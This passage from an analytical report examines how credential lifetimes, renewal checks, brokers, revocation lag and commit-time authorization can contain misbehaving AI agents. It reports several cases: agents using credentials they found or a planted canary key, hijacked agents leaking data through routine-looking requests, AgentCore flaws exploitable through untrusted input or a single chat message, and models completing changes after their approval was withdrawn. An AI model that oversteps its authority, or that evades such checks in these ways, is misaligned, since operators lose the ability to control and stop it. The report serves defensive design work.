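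Salesloft cut all of Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, too late to prevent the bulk export of Cloudflare's data three days earlier. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention the token theft. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August.

The stolen support cases also contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens, which customers had pasted into their messages. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. The intruders were looking for secrets like these. They had tried one on 9 August, three days before they got into Cloudflare's Salesforce account, but the attempt failed because the token was no longer valid. This is a small example of an invalid token blocking a real attacker's attempt, though Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from.

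Afterwards, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for services connected to its Salesforce account every week. This would be a sound defense against tokens stolen months earlier, but its effect on a newly stolen token depends on how fast the thief works. The intruder took four days and 13 hours to get from first login to bulk export. Under the window model, a thief that slow who starts at a random point in the week has a 35% chance of finishing before the secret is replaced. The intruder may have been slow only because there was no need to hurry, and a thief who went straight to the three-minute export would almost certainly succeed.

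### Web certificates: from five years to 47 days

The longest-running test of shorter lifetimes is on the web. A web certificate is a signed file that links a site's name to a public key, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. Anyone who has the matching private key and can intercept the site's traffic can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or the browser learns that the issuer has revoked it.

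Browsers often don't learn that a certificate has been revoked. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, explain that Chrome and Edge did not check individual sites' certificates for revocation, partly because checking slows page loading and tells a third party which sites people visit. Firefox and Safari did check, but usually accepted the certificate if no answer came, so an attacker who could intercept traffic could block the answer. Revocation is also slow to take effect. Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, note that systems often store a "still valid" answer for up to seven days, during which an attacker can replay it.

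In *Voting Period Begins*, Wilson (2025), who works at Apple, cited these failures as part of the case for shorter certificate lifetimes. Wilson argued that revocation protects people only if several parties act in time, and that they often don't, even when the rules set a deadline. Browsers, by contrast, enforce expiry dates very reliably. Revocation has since improved in at least one browser. Ferry and colleagues report that Firefox now updates a compact list of revoked certificates every 12 hours.

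The CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate issuers and browser makers set the rules, passed Wilson's proposal in April 2025. The forum's first rules had allowed certificates to last five years, and by 2020 the maximum was down to 398 days. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum for new certificates fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

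Wilson cited a study by Ma and colleagues that estimates how much exposure shorter certificate lifetimes would remove. The researchers looked for stale certificates, where someone who should no longer be able to impersonate a site still held a working key for it. Certificates went stale when a key leaked, a domain changed owners, or a site left a hosting service that had managed its keys (Cloudflare, in their data). The researchers then moved these certificates' expiry dates earlier, as if a lower maximum lifetime had applied, and counted how many days of exposure disappeared.

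| Maximum lifetime | Leaked key | New domain owner | Site left Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 days | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| 90 days | 75% | 87% | 75% |
| 45 days | 90% | 97% | 98% |

The paper's introduction puts the reduction from the 90-day limit at 29–67%, but its abstract, results and conclusion all put it at about 75% or more. Ma's slides for the forum, *Stale TLS Certificates* (2024), also use the 75% figure.

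A 90-day limit on certificate lifetimes would cut the time during which leaked keys could be used for impersonation by three-quarters, but it would prevent hardly any leaks. Only 1% of key compromises in the study happened more than 90 days after the certificate was issued. In the other 99%, the thief would still have got a working key, but with less time to use it. The limit would greatly hinder a thief who needs months, but not one who needs only an afternoon. Ma and colleagues measured how long impersonation was possible and had no data on how often anyone attempted it.

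The real reductions have also had less effect so far than the simulation suggests they should. After the limit fell to 398 days in September 2020, the average exposure from changes of domain ownership stayed about the same into 2021, although the longest exposures had become rarer after an earlier cut. The data end in July 2021, less than a year after the change, so they may not show its full effect. Ma and colleagues also caution that software may keep renewing a certificate automatically after the situation has changed, but their simulation assumes that nobody renews the certificates that expire early.

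Ferry and colleagues, from GitGuardian and Google, provide a rough comparison between credentials that expire and those that don't. They matched 42,690 private keys leaked since 2021 to certificates in public logs. In September 2025, only 2,622 of the keys, or 6%, still had a valid certificate. GitGuardian's report adds that only about half of the keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, so a fairer figure is about 12%. Among the secrets in GitGuardian's retests, many of which have no expiry date, 64% to 77% were still valid. Revocation explains little of the difference, since the researchers found only 80 revoked certificates among those that had not expired. The two groups contain different kinds of secret with different owners, but the gap is large enough that expiry probably accounts for much of it.

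Some owners in this study reused their keys when they renewed their certificates, so the keys outlived the certificates. One key was linked to 4,614 certificates over three years. Although each certificate expired on time, a thief with a copy of the key could have kept using it with the next certificate. Ferry and colleagues therefore want owners to create a new key at every renewal.

### Browser sessions that a thief cannot renew

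Google has built this principle into its Chrome browser. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a bearer token that keeps the person logged in. Criminals use malware to copy these cookies and sell them. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* explains that a stolen cookie bypasses two-factor authentication and keeps working even after the victim removes the malware.

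*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes Google's remedy for cookie theft, which became generally available to Chrome users on Windows in April 2026. At login, a security chip in the computer creates a private key that nobody can copy off the machine. The website then issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove that it has the key each time it requests a new one. A thief can still use a stolen cookie from another computer, but only until it expires.

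The short cookie lifetime and the key are both necessary. If the cookies lasted for months, a thief would rarely need to renew one, so the key would protect very little. If the website renewed short-lived cookies for anyone who presented a current one, a thief could keep the session going indefinitely.

Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, but they give no figure and don't say what the comparison was. Some thieves may also have switched to unprotected sessions, in which case theft overall would have fallen less than theft of protected sessions. The result is encouraging, but the reasons to expect the mechanism to work are stronger than the published evidence that it does.

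Google's first announcement of device-bound session credentials acknowledged that a browser cannot protect cookies from malware that has the same access to the computer as the browser. VPN Central's *Google Chrome’s Device-Bound Session Credentials Are Now GA to Block Account Takeovers* adds that malware on the victim's machine may still be able to act through the open session. Such malware doesn't have to steal the cookie or the key, because Chrome renews the session for it.

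### How far an agent resembles these thieves

Expiry worked, or would have worked, in these cases because the thief was outside the system with a copy of a credential, used it slowly or late, and could not renew it. An AI agent is sometimes in the same position, as the agents at PocketOS and Hugging Face were when they used credentials they had found. The evidence from leaked secrets applies almost directly to such credentials. Even a limit of several weeks would disable most of the keys that now stay active for years.

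The Salesloft intruders could wait for weeks because their stolen tokens kept working. Shorter token lifetimes would have stopped the campaign as it happened, but thieves who know that a token will soon expire have a reason to use it at once, and an agent can do that more easily than a person can. Estimates based on how long past thieves waited therefore probably overstate how much harm expiry would prevent once everyone had adopted it.

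An agent that misuses the credential its operator gave it is more like malware on the victim's own computer than a thief with a copied cookie, because the agent's runtime renews the credential for it.

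## What if the agent can renew its own credential?

In the window model, nobody renews the agent's credential. If the issuer does renew it, containment depends on what the issuer checks at each renewal.

### What the issuer checks

When a person connects an agent to a service through OAuth, the agent's runtime often receives a refresh token like the ones the Salesloft thieves took. To renew access, the runtime sends this token to the issuer, which checks that it is genuine, unexpired and issued to that program.

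*OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Apps* (2023), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, sets extra rules for programs that run in a browser. The issuer must either replace the refresh token at every use or tie it to its rightful sender. Replacement helps expose theft because either the thief or the program will eventually present a token that the other has already used. It does not expose a misbehaving agent this way, because nobody else is using the agent's token.

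The draft also requires refresh tokens to have a maximum lifetime or to expire after a period of disuse. Only a maximum lifetime would stop a busy agent, because its token never goes unused long enough to expire. Under the draft, an issuer that replaces a token with a fixed end date must keep the same date. With an eight-hour maximum, an agent can keep renewing access tokens that last only minutes, but it has to stop after eight hours unless a person approves it again.

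Workload identity replaces the refresh token with a platform that verifies the running program's identity. On a server rented from AWS, the operator attaches a role to the machine, and programs on it fetch the role's temporary credentials from a local address. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, AWS rotates these credentials automatically and provides new ones at least five minutes before the old ones expire. This overlap lets both legitimate work and misuse continue without interruption. Some systems also require periodic attestation, but a hijacked agent can pass it.

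A credential broker sits between the agent and the services it uses, and holds the long-lived credentials so that the agent doesn't have them. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes a broker with two parts. Suppose an agent that manages cloud servers needs to read their performance figures. The agent sends its identity and a description of the task to a policy component, which checks the agent's permissions, its usual behaviour and the risk. If the policy component signs an approval, a separate component issues a read-only token that lasts 60 seconds. The agent must make a new request for its next action. In a stricter design, the broker calls the service itself and returns only the result.

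Hartman's broker checks much more than the other two mechanisms, but the agent itself supplies the purpose of each request. In Hartman's example, the agent's duties also include querying a database and sending alerts through Slack, a workplace chat service. A hijacked agent could make two routine-looking requests, one to query the database and one to post an alert, and put customer data in the alert. Limits on aggregation would address harm from combining permitted steps, but Surapani and colleagues list them among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

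### How long a weak check takes to stop an agent

Let q be the probability that the issuer catches a misbehaving agent at a renewal check and refuses to renew its credential. If the checks are independent, stopping the agent takes 1/q checks on average, or a time of about T/q. With a window T of 15 minutes and a q of 5%, that is 20 checks, or five hours. The issuer would stop half of such agents within about three and a half hours, but one in twenty would still be working after fourteen and a half.

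Renewal also changes the chance that an agent completes a particular harm. For a harm shorter than the window, starting at a random moment, a renewal falls due during the harm with probability h/T, and the issuer then refuses it with probability q. The agent therefore succeeds with probability

P = 1 − q × h/T.

When q is 100%, this formula is the same as the earlier one without renewal, and a harmful action that takes six minutes has a 60% chance of succeeding within a 15-minute window. When q is 5%, that chance rises to 98%.

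An agent that needs longer to do harm has to pass several checks, so its chance of success is roughly (1 − q) raised to the power h/T. Even a weak check would therefore be a strong defense against an operation that lasts for days. An hour-long operation like the one Sysdig recorded would face four checks and succeed 81% of the time. Over the 60 hours that OpenAI's agent spent inside Hugging Face, it would have faced 240 checks, and its chance of passing them all would have been about 1 in 220,000.

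That last figure is too good to rely on, because checks tend to fail repeatedly for the same reason. If an issuer's rules don't cover what the agent is doing, the 240th check will miss it just as the first did. A q of 5% could also mean that the issuer always catches certain kinds of misuse, committed by 5% of misbehaving agents, and never refuses a renewal to the other 95%.

Shortening the window makes checks more frequent but leaves less behaviour to examine at each one. Suppose the issuer examines only what the agent has done since the last renewal, and misbehaviour produces detectable evidence at a steady rate λ. Then q = 1 − e^(−λT), and if q is 5% at 15 minutes, λ is about 0.0034 per minute. The table compares this case with one in which q stays at 5% regardless of the window's length.

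| Authority window | Credentials in an eight-hour job | Average time to a stop, q fixed at 5% | Average time to a stop, q depends on behaviour since last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8 | 20 hours | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 4 hours 55 minutes |
| 1 minute | 480 | 20 minutes | 4 hours 53 minutes |

In the last column, shortening the window from 15 minutes to one takes 15 times as many credentials and stops the agent only seven minutes sooner. Shorter windows can even make detection worse. If an issuer flags any agent that copies more than 1,000 records between renewals, an agent copying 100 a minute exceeds the limit in a 15-minute window but not in a five-minute one. Keeping a running total for the whole job would fix this.

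More frequent checks also produce more mistakes. If each check wrongly refuses an honest agent 1% of the time, an eight-hour job with 15-minute credentials has a 27% chance of at least one wrong refusal. With one-minute credentials, the chance is over 99%.

Some experiments with decoys suggest how much a catch rate depends on the kind of misuse. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a group of AI agents attacking a server that gave them a canary credential, a fake key planted as bait. Any agent that used the canary automatically lost its access. In one run, three agents lost access between 39 and 59 seconds after the server gave out the bait, and the server denied all 58 of their later requests. None of the agents in that run exported any data, but the defense was only partly responsible, because all 90 of their export attempts went to an address that did not exist.

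A canary therefore stops agents that try to use it much sooner than a 15-minute renewal check would, but it can't catch an agent that misuses only the credential its operator gave it. In another run in *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the "leaked" one anyway and lost its access. This contradicts Hartman's claim that the use of a canary is "an immediate and unambiguous indicator of compromise".

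### Making renewal a decision

An issuer can raise q by checking whether the work should continue, as well as whether the program is genuine. One way to do this is to issue a separate credential for each task. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) proposes a language for setting rules between people and coding agents. Under it, an agent cannot start a task without a token, which it cannot create itself. Validators, which are checks outside the agent's control, issue the token after evaluating the task. If work stops overnight, the system discards the token and the validators evaluate the task again in the morning, because circumstances may have changed.

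The time spent on validation grows with the number of tasks. If each validation takes 30 seconds and a job has 200 tasks, validation adds 100 minutes. An operator can save time by defining larger tasks, but each token then authorises more. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes a separate risk in resuming work. An agent restored from a saved state words its requests slightly differently, so a service may treat a repeated request as new and carry out an irreversible action twice. A second validation helps prevent this only if the validators know what the agent has already done.

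Another approach is a lease, which lapses unless a supervisor keeps extending it. The supervisor sends a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and the issuer renews the agent's credential only while the signal continues. The agent cannot extend its own authority, and it stops by default if the supervisor fails or loses contact. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that such limits work when every use of the authority goes through the issuer and the limits also cover credentials derived from the first one and operations that a service has already accepted. A heartbeat that only confirms that the supervising software is running has a q of zero for misuse. To raise q, the supervisor has to examine the agent's work before sending the signal.

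Leases make long jobs depend on the supervisor's reliability. Suppose one heartbeat in 1,000 goes missing and the agent needs one every minute. If a single miss ends the lease, an eight-hour job has a 38% chance of being interrupted. If the lease ends only after three misses in a row, the chance falls below one in a million, provided the misses are independent. But the agent then keeps its authority for up to about three minutes after the supervisor stops sending heartbeats.

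The third approach is to ask a person. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's key in secure hardware. A person would read a plain-language mandate for the agent and sign it with a passkey, the kind of login key that phones store. Routine calls would then need only the mandate, and the service could ask the person to approve others. Hartman's broker similarly approves low-risk requests automatically and requires a person's immediate approval for destructive ones.

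Having a person approve every renewal would be impractical. Someone who supervised 100 agents with 15-minute credentials would receive a request every nine seconds on average, and would probably start approving them without reading. An overnight job would stop at its first renewal. Approving only the mandate and the riskiest actions takes much less attention, but then nobody reviews misuse that consists of routine calls, such as the leak through Slack. People also change their minds after approving something. *Always-On Agents* reports that researchers have done almost no work on retiring a token when the consent behind it has lapsed.

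Even a good renewal check happens only at intervals. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that ordinary expiry is too coarse for how fast agents act. It favours adding CAEP, a protocol that lets an identity system send warnings to services as soon as it has them. An operator with good monitoring could then act on a warning immediately and would have less need for very short expiry windows.

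### Does a broker confine misuse to the agent's own session?

Defenders of brokers and proof of possession can accept that renewal checks miss a lot of misuse. They reply that the attacker can at least use the agent's authority only through the agent while it runs. Hartman goes further, arguing that an attacker who hijacks the server-monitoring agent gets one read-only token that expires within a minute, and cannot reach the database or Slack because those credentials do not exist yet.

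Hartman is right about a thief who copies the token, but a hijacked agent can go on to request the database credential from the broker, and its normal duties give the broker a reason to approve the request. The agent can gain access to everything the broker will approve before the session ends, which may be far more than one token allows.

DPoP, the most common form of proof of possession for OAuth tokens, has a similar limit. The program creates a key pair, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. With each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short proof that includes the request's address and the time. *RFC 9449*, which defines DPoP, acknowledges that hostile code running inside a web application can use the signing key without extracting it, and says there is "most likely no feasible defense" at that level except to keep such code out. A hijacked agent's runtime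 likewise signs whatever the model requests.

The attacker may also be able to use the token outside the session. Code with access to the key can sign proofs for future use and send them elsewhere along with the token. A mailing list message (IETF, 2021) pointed out that this is possible when the program's legitimate user is the attacker, a position close to that of a misaligned agent. The message proposed that the server supply a value that each proof must include, so that proofs signed in advance stop working when the server changes the value.

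Keeping keys away from the model helps too. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose a credential wallet, a separate program that signs for the agent without revealing its keys. They say the wallet reduces but does not eliminate the risk of credential theft. In their example, a travel agent with a $5,000 budget passes $1,500 of it to a second agent that books flights, and services check that each delegation only narrows the authority. If an outsider hijacked the second agent, the narrower scope would limit the loss to $1,500, whatever the token's lifetime.

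Two findings about AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, show how little an attacker may need to get into a session and how far the session's authority can extend. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust reported that a specially written software package name was enough to run commands in the sandbox where an agent executes code. The researchers could then read the temporary credentials of the role attached to that sandbox (Mascellino, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*). The attack required a vulnerable version of AWS's software, an attached role, and an attacker able to influence the package name, for instance through untrusted content that the agent processed.

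AWS fixed the flaw in April, but BeyondTrust's researcher bypassed the fix, according to Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026). AWS issued a second fix in July. In its security bulletin on the second flaw, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), AWS tells customers who cannot upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated input to the feature.

The sandbox's isolation held throughout, and the credentials were already temporary. The possible damage depended on the role's permissions. Mascellino reports that misuse could look like legitimate activity in AWS's logs, so a renewal check based on those logs would have a low q. Code that stayed in the sandbox could probably also read the next set of credentials.

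The second finding contradicts the claim of confinement. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes research that Zenity Labs, another security group, published in October. One chat message to a publicly reachable agent was enough to obtain its credentials. Because the default role was too broad, these credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations and stored API keys. AWS does not consider this a vulnerability, though Zenity says AWS narrowed the role sometime between June and the end of September. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that in December AWS previewed a separate identity for each agent, which could make roles easier to keep apart.

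Confinement is still useful where roles are narrow and keys cannot be exported. If every request has to pass through one broker, an operator can cut the agent off there without searching for copied tokens.

The same arrangement makes the broker a valuable target. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for dozens of AI services. Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign affected 500,000 corporate identities, and proposes the two-part broker partly to prevent a repeat. An intruder who takes over the policy component gets no credentials, and one who takes over the issuing component cannot approve requests. But an intruder who copied long-lived credentials from the broker's store could use them without approval for as long as they remained valid.

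## Does an agent's reach end when its credential expires or is revoked?

An agent can't make new requests with a credential that has expired or that an operator has revoked. Anything the agent started earlier may continue, because many services check a request when they accept it and don't check again when they carry it out later.

### What outlives the credential

Suppose a purchasing agent has a token that expires after 15 minutes. In that time, it can queue a payment for another program to make overnight, schedule an order that repeats every week until someone deletes it, or reserve stock that the supplier's system later turns into a purchase. If the token's scope allows, the agent can also create an API key for a second agent, with its own expiry date or none. Each of these steps can take a single request, so a five-minute token would permit them too. An operator can't simply forbid these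 features, because honest agents also rely on them.

Permission decisions can also outlive a credential if a service stores them. Microsoft warns that people editing an Office document together may keep access after a policy change until they close the document. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists a similar flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent product. An action that the policy allowed could wait in a queue and still run after the operator had tightened the policy. The fix checks the current policy when the system delivers the queued action.

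Shutting down the agent's machine doesn't end its authority either, because, as Google Cloud warns, tokens copied to another computer keep working.

### A cancelled task that still takes effect

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang describe an operator who does everything that seems necessary to stop a task, but the task takes effect anyway. In their example, two independent sources of authority, which can be thought of as departments A and B, have each authorised a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for others.

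An agent working for department A reserves something with an outside provider and puts a message on a queue telling a worker to complete the transaction. The operator then decides to stop A's work, sends a cancellation and gets a success response, revokes the token that started the task, and sees the agent's process exit. But the message was already on the queue, so the worker picks it up and completes the transaction.

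All three signals were accurate, but none of them affected the message. The success response meant that the system had accepted a request to cancel, which is all that cancellation guarantees in the Model Context Protocol and in A2A. The revocation disabled one token, and the exit ended one process.

Shutting down the worker would have prevented the transaction, but it would also have stopped department B's legitimate jobs. Leaving the worker running could let department A's leftover work continue under B's authority.

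### Cut and fence

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that retires one source of authority without disturbing the others. A central ledger numbers each generation of a department's authority, and the protocol begins with a "cut" that permanently retires the current generation. The issuer then no longer creates or extends any credential that depends on that generation. The cut also freezes a list of the services involved and of the messages already in transit.

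The cut alone does not stop work that the agent has already sent out. To stop that work, each service has to install a fence, a local record that makes it reject any action relying on the retired generation. Services install their fences at different times, so some may accept old work after the cut. They must issue a receipt for every such action, so the operator has an exact list of what was accepted.

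The protocol then requires exactly one recorded outcome for every message on the frozen list: a service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Without this step, two services could each correctly report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them.

If department B had independently authorised some of the remaining work, that work can continue once the system has formally switched it to B's current approval. The switch must not change or widen the operation. A job that needed approval from both departments must stop when A's approval ends.

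The protocol ends by reporting that the old authority is finished, that something is still live, or that the answer is indeterminate. It never counts a timeout as success, and it counts expiry as proof that a credential is finished only if the service has a trustworthy clock.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 scenarios, and all ended as expected. In the most informative ones, the worker received an action before the operator intervened, and the type of intervention varied. The action took effect in two runs with only a cancellation, even though the worker had already acknowledged it, and in a run with a cut but no fence. In two runs with both a cut and a fence, the service rejected the action, and it did so again after a restart and when a process tried to act on out-of-date information. Because the scheduled action was the same each time, the tests are good evidence that the fence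 is what stops late work. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

The tests used a ledger and a worker process on local storage, with harmless records in place of real payments or deletions, and involved no cloud provider. Zhu and Wang argue for their claims about token revocation and process exit but did not test them. Their safety proof assumes that the operator has listed every service and channel the authority can reach, and that every protected action passes through a service with a fence. If one service can neither install a fence nor report its unfinished work, the result stays indeterminate. An agent that deals with outside suppliers will probably meet many such services. The protocol also can't undo an action that a service accepted before its fence went up, or erase information the agent has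 already seen.

### How quickly revocation works

Most operators have no such protocol and depend on ordinary revocation. The damage then depends on two delays. One is the time d that someone or something needs to detect the misbehaviour and order the revocation. The other is the revocation lag ℓ, the time until every service refuses the credential. If the credential has time r left when the misbehaviour starts and nobody renews it, the agent can keep making requests for

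min(r, d + ℓ).

Microsoft has tried to make ℓ small with continuous access evaluation, a system based on the CAEP warning protocol. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), older methods had services ask the issuer whether a token was still valid, or relied on client programs to report revocations. In Microsoft's system, which became generally available in January 2022, the issuer and the services send each other warnings.

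For example, when an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Microsoft's identity system, Entra, notifies the email service. The next time the user's program presents its token, the email service refuses it, even though the token has not expired. The program then has to return to Entra, which reconsiders the user's access and asks for a new login. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but says that notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Microsoft says that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, could take up to an hour to react to a deleted account when it had to wait for tokens to expire.

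Because Microsoft can quickly revoke tokens held by programs that support its revocation system, it lengthened those tokens' lifetimes to as much as 28 hours. Other programs keep the one-hour default. Microsoft had first tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks." The usual advice for agents is to shorten token lifetimes, and whether Microsoft's approach is safer depends on detecting misbehavior in time to revoke the token.

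Suppose monitoring detects an agent's misbehaviour after ten minutes and the warning takes the full 15 minutes to arrive. With a revocable 28-hour token, the agent can act for about 25 minutes. With a one-hour token and no revocation, it can act for 30 minutes on average. If nobody detects the misbehaviour, the average is 14 hours with the longer token and still 30 minutes with the shorter one. With a 15-minute lag, the longer token is therefore safer only if detection takes less than about 15 minutes. Combining one-hour tokens with revocation would be safer than either, at about 20 minutes with detection and 30 without, but it would reduce reliability, which Microsoft wanted to avoid.

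Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues that longer credential lifetimes are not necessarily good, because the case for them depends on applications supporting continuous access evaluation. The system is also weak at detecting misbehaving agents. Four of the five events that trigger a warning are deliberate changes to an account, such as disabling it or resetting its password. Only the fifth, a finding that the user is at high risk, comes from automated detection, and SharePoint, where many companies keep their files, does not support it. An agent that quietly copies documents from SharePoint would therefore keep its access until someone noticed and acted.

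Revocation lags vary widely, even within one company. Leon (2026) measured some of these lags for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and kept sending three to five requests a second until none succeeded. The table combines these results with the providers' own figures.

| What the operator changes | Time until it takes full effect |
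|---|---|
| Deletes an AWS access key | About 4 seconds (earlier research cited by Leon) |
| Deletes a Google service account key | About 5 seconds (Leon) |
| Deletes a newer-format Gemini API key | About 1 minute (Leon) |
| Changes a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or more (Google Cloud) |
| Revokes a Microsoft 365 user's sessions | Up to 15 minutes (Microsoft) |
| Deletes a standard Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 (Leon) |
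| Removes someone from a Google Cloud group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours (Google Cloud) |
| Removes someone from a Microsoft group | Up to a day (Microsoft) |

The policy and group figures for Google come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. They matter because an operator may try to contain an agent by removing it from a group, which can be far slower than revoking its credential.

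Deleted Google API keys kept working for a time because the deletion reached some servers later than others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Meanwhile, the console displayed a message to the owner that the key could no longer be used. Google at first declined to fix the delay, then reopened Leon's report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

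A lag of this size undermines the practice of creating a key for one task and deleting it afterwards. If an agent gets a Google key for a five-minute task, the key may work for 28 minutes. A signed token with its own expiry time avoids this problem. Even AWS's four-second lag can be enough to preserve access. The researcher who measured it found that a deleted key could still be used to create new credentials in that time.

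AWS temporary credentials last one hour by default, and customers can extend that to 12 hours. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how an operator can end them early by attaching a rule to the role that rejects every session started before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to give the rule time to spread. Sessions started after the cutoff work normally, so revocation may interrupt an agent for only half a minute if its runtime can still assume the role. To keep the agent out, an operator must also block renewal. The rule applies to everyone using the role, so if 100 agents share it, revoking access because of one agent ends the sessions of all 100.

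Revocation is simpler if a broker gives the agent only a reference to the real credential. *AI Identity* notes that an operator then only has to cancel the reference. But cancelling it does not remove a payment the agent has already queued.

### Checking authority at the moment of action

A service could catch the queued payment by checking the agent's authority again just before making the payment. Santos-Grueiro develops this idea into a rule called commit-time authorization, which requires a service to check an agent's authority in the same indivisible step that makes the action permanent.

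The study starts from 17 security advisories for flaws that developers have since fixed in three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered. One product showed the user a command without its arguments, and another checked out a different version of a plugin from the one the user had approved.

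Shorter approvals might have narrowed the opportunity in the five cases that involved a change, but they would not have helped in the other 12. The advisories don't measure how common either problem is, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw and the selection excluded several related types of flaw.

Commit-time authorization addresses both problems by requiring a complete justification for the exact action. A live approval must name the action and its target. The facts behind the approval must still hold, any steps it depends on must be finished, and the branch of work that produced the request must not have been cancelled.

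A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. A system that checks each condition separately will find that the first manager's approval is live and that the second manager's matches version 8, so it will allow the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

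The timing of the check matters just as much. In tests on three small services, Santos-Grueiro tried 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions against each defense. With no defense, all 12 unauthorised actions took effect. A final check of the resource alone stopped only three, partly because authority could still end between the check and the action. Services that checked the full justification in the same step as the write stopped all 12. Every defense let the authorised actions through.

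The approval and the resource often belong to different services, which makes it difficult to check the approval and make the change in a single indivisible step. In Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, the approval service issues a reservation that permits one exact action, works once and soon expires. The service holding the resource uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires. Short-lived authority helps here because a ten-second reservation limits the use of an outdated approval to about ten seconds.

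Very short reservations can block legitimate work. When 16 programs shared one client process on a desktop computer, nearly 99% of actions on separate targets finished within a one-second limit, but almost none finished within a 100-millisecond limit. On cloud machines where each program had its own process, about 96% met the 100-millisecond limit.

### Do agents notice that their approval has gone?

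A service would need these checks less if agents reliably stopped when they lost permission. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved making lasting changes to records. Under the instructions, the agent could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In some runs the agent got no signal, in others it got a factual notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

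| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Checked status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

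Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. In 22 of the 36 cases without a signal, the agent could not discover the change, so completing the task was bound to break the rule. The other 14 are a fairer test because the agent could have found the change with its ordinary reading tools. GPT still completed 8 of these 14 tasks without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable completed 6 of the 11 it answered without authority.

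Timely notice nearly eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. It worked less well for Qwen, a small, old model, mainly because Qwen sent 12 of its 15 unauthorised changes along with its preparations, before the notice could arrive. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, the only model that used it in most runs.

These agents broke the rule because their information was outdated, and the study did not make them hostile. A misaligned agent could receive the notice and continue anyway, but protected services would still refuse it. In the same tasks, those services allowed no unauthorised changes from any model. This result follows from the design, since the services enforced the same rule that the study used to label changes as unauthorised.

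In an experiment with a longer coding job, each agent had to fix an old bug in a software library, test the fix and publish it to production. The owner silently withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read the approval. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made four attempts each. When the publishing service checked only that the code and its target were consistent, the fix reached production in all 12 runs despite the revocation. The code passed its tests every time, so a team that looked only at the results would have seen 12 successes. When the service also checked the approval as it published, none of the 12 runs reached production. In 11 of them, the agent then published to a staging area for which it had separate permission, as instructed. Qwen and Gemma rarely got far enough to publish anything.

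Standard benchmarks can miss the same problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of agents, and withdrew it just before the agent was due to change the customer's record. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in every unprotected run, and the official scoring gave them full credit because it checks only the final database.

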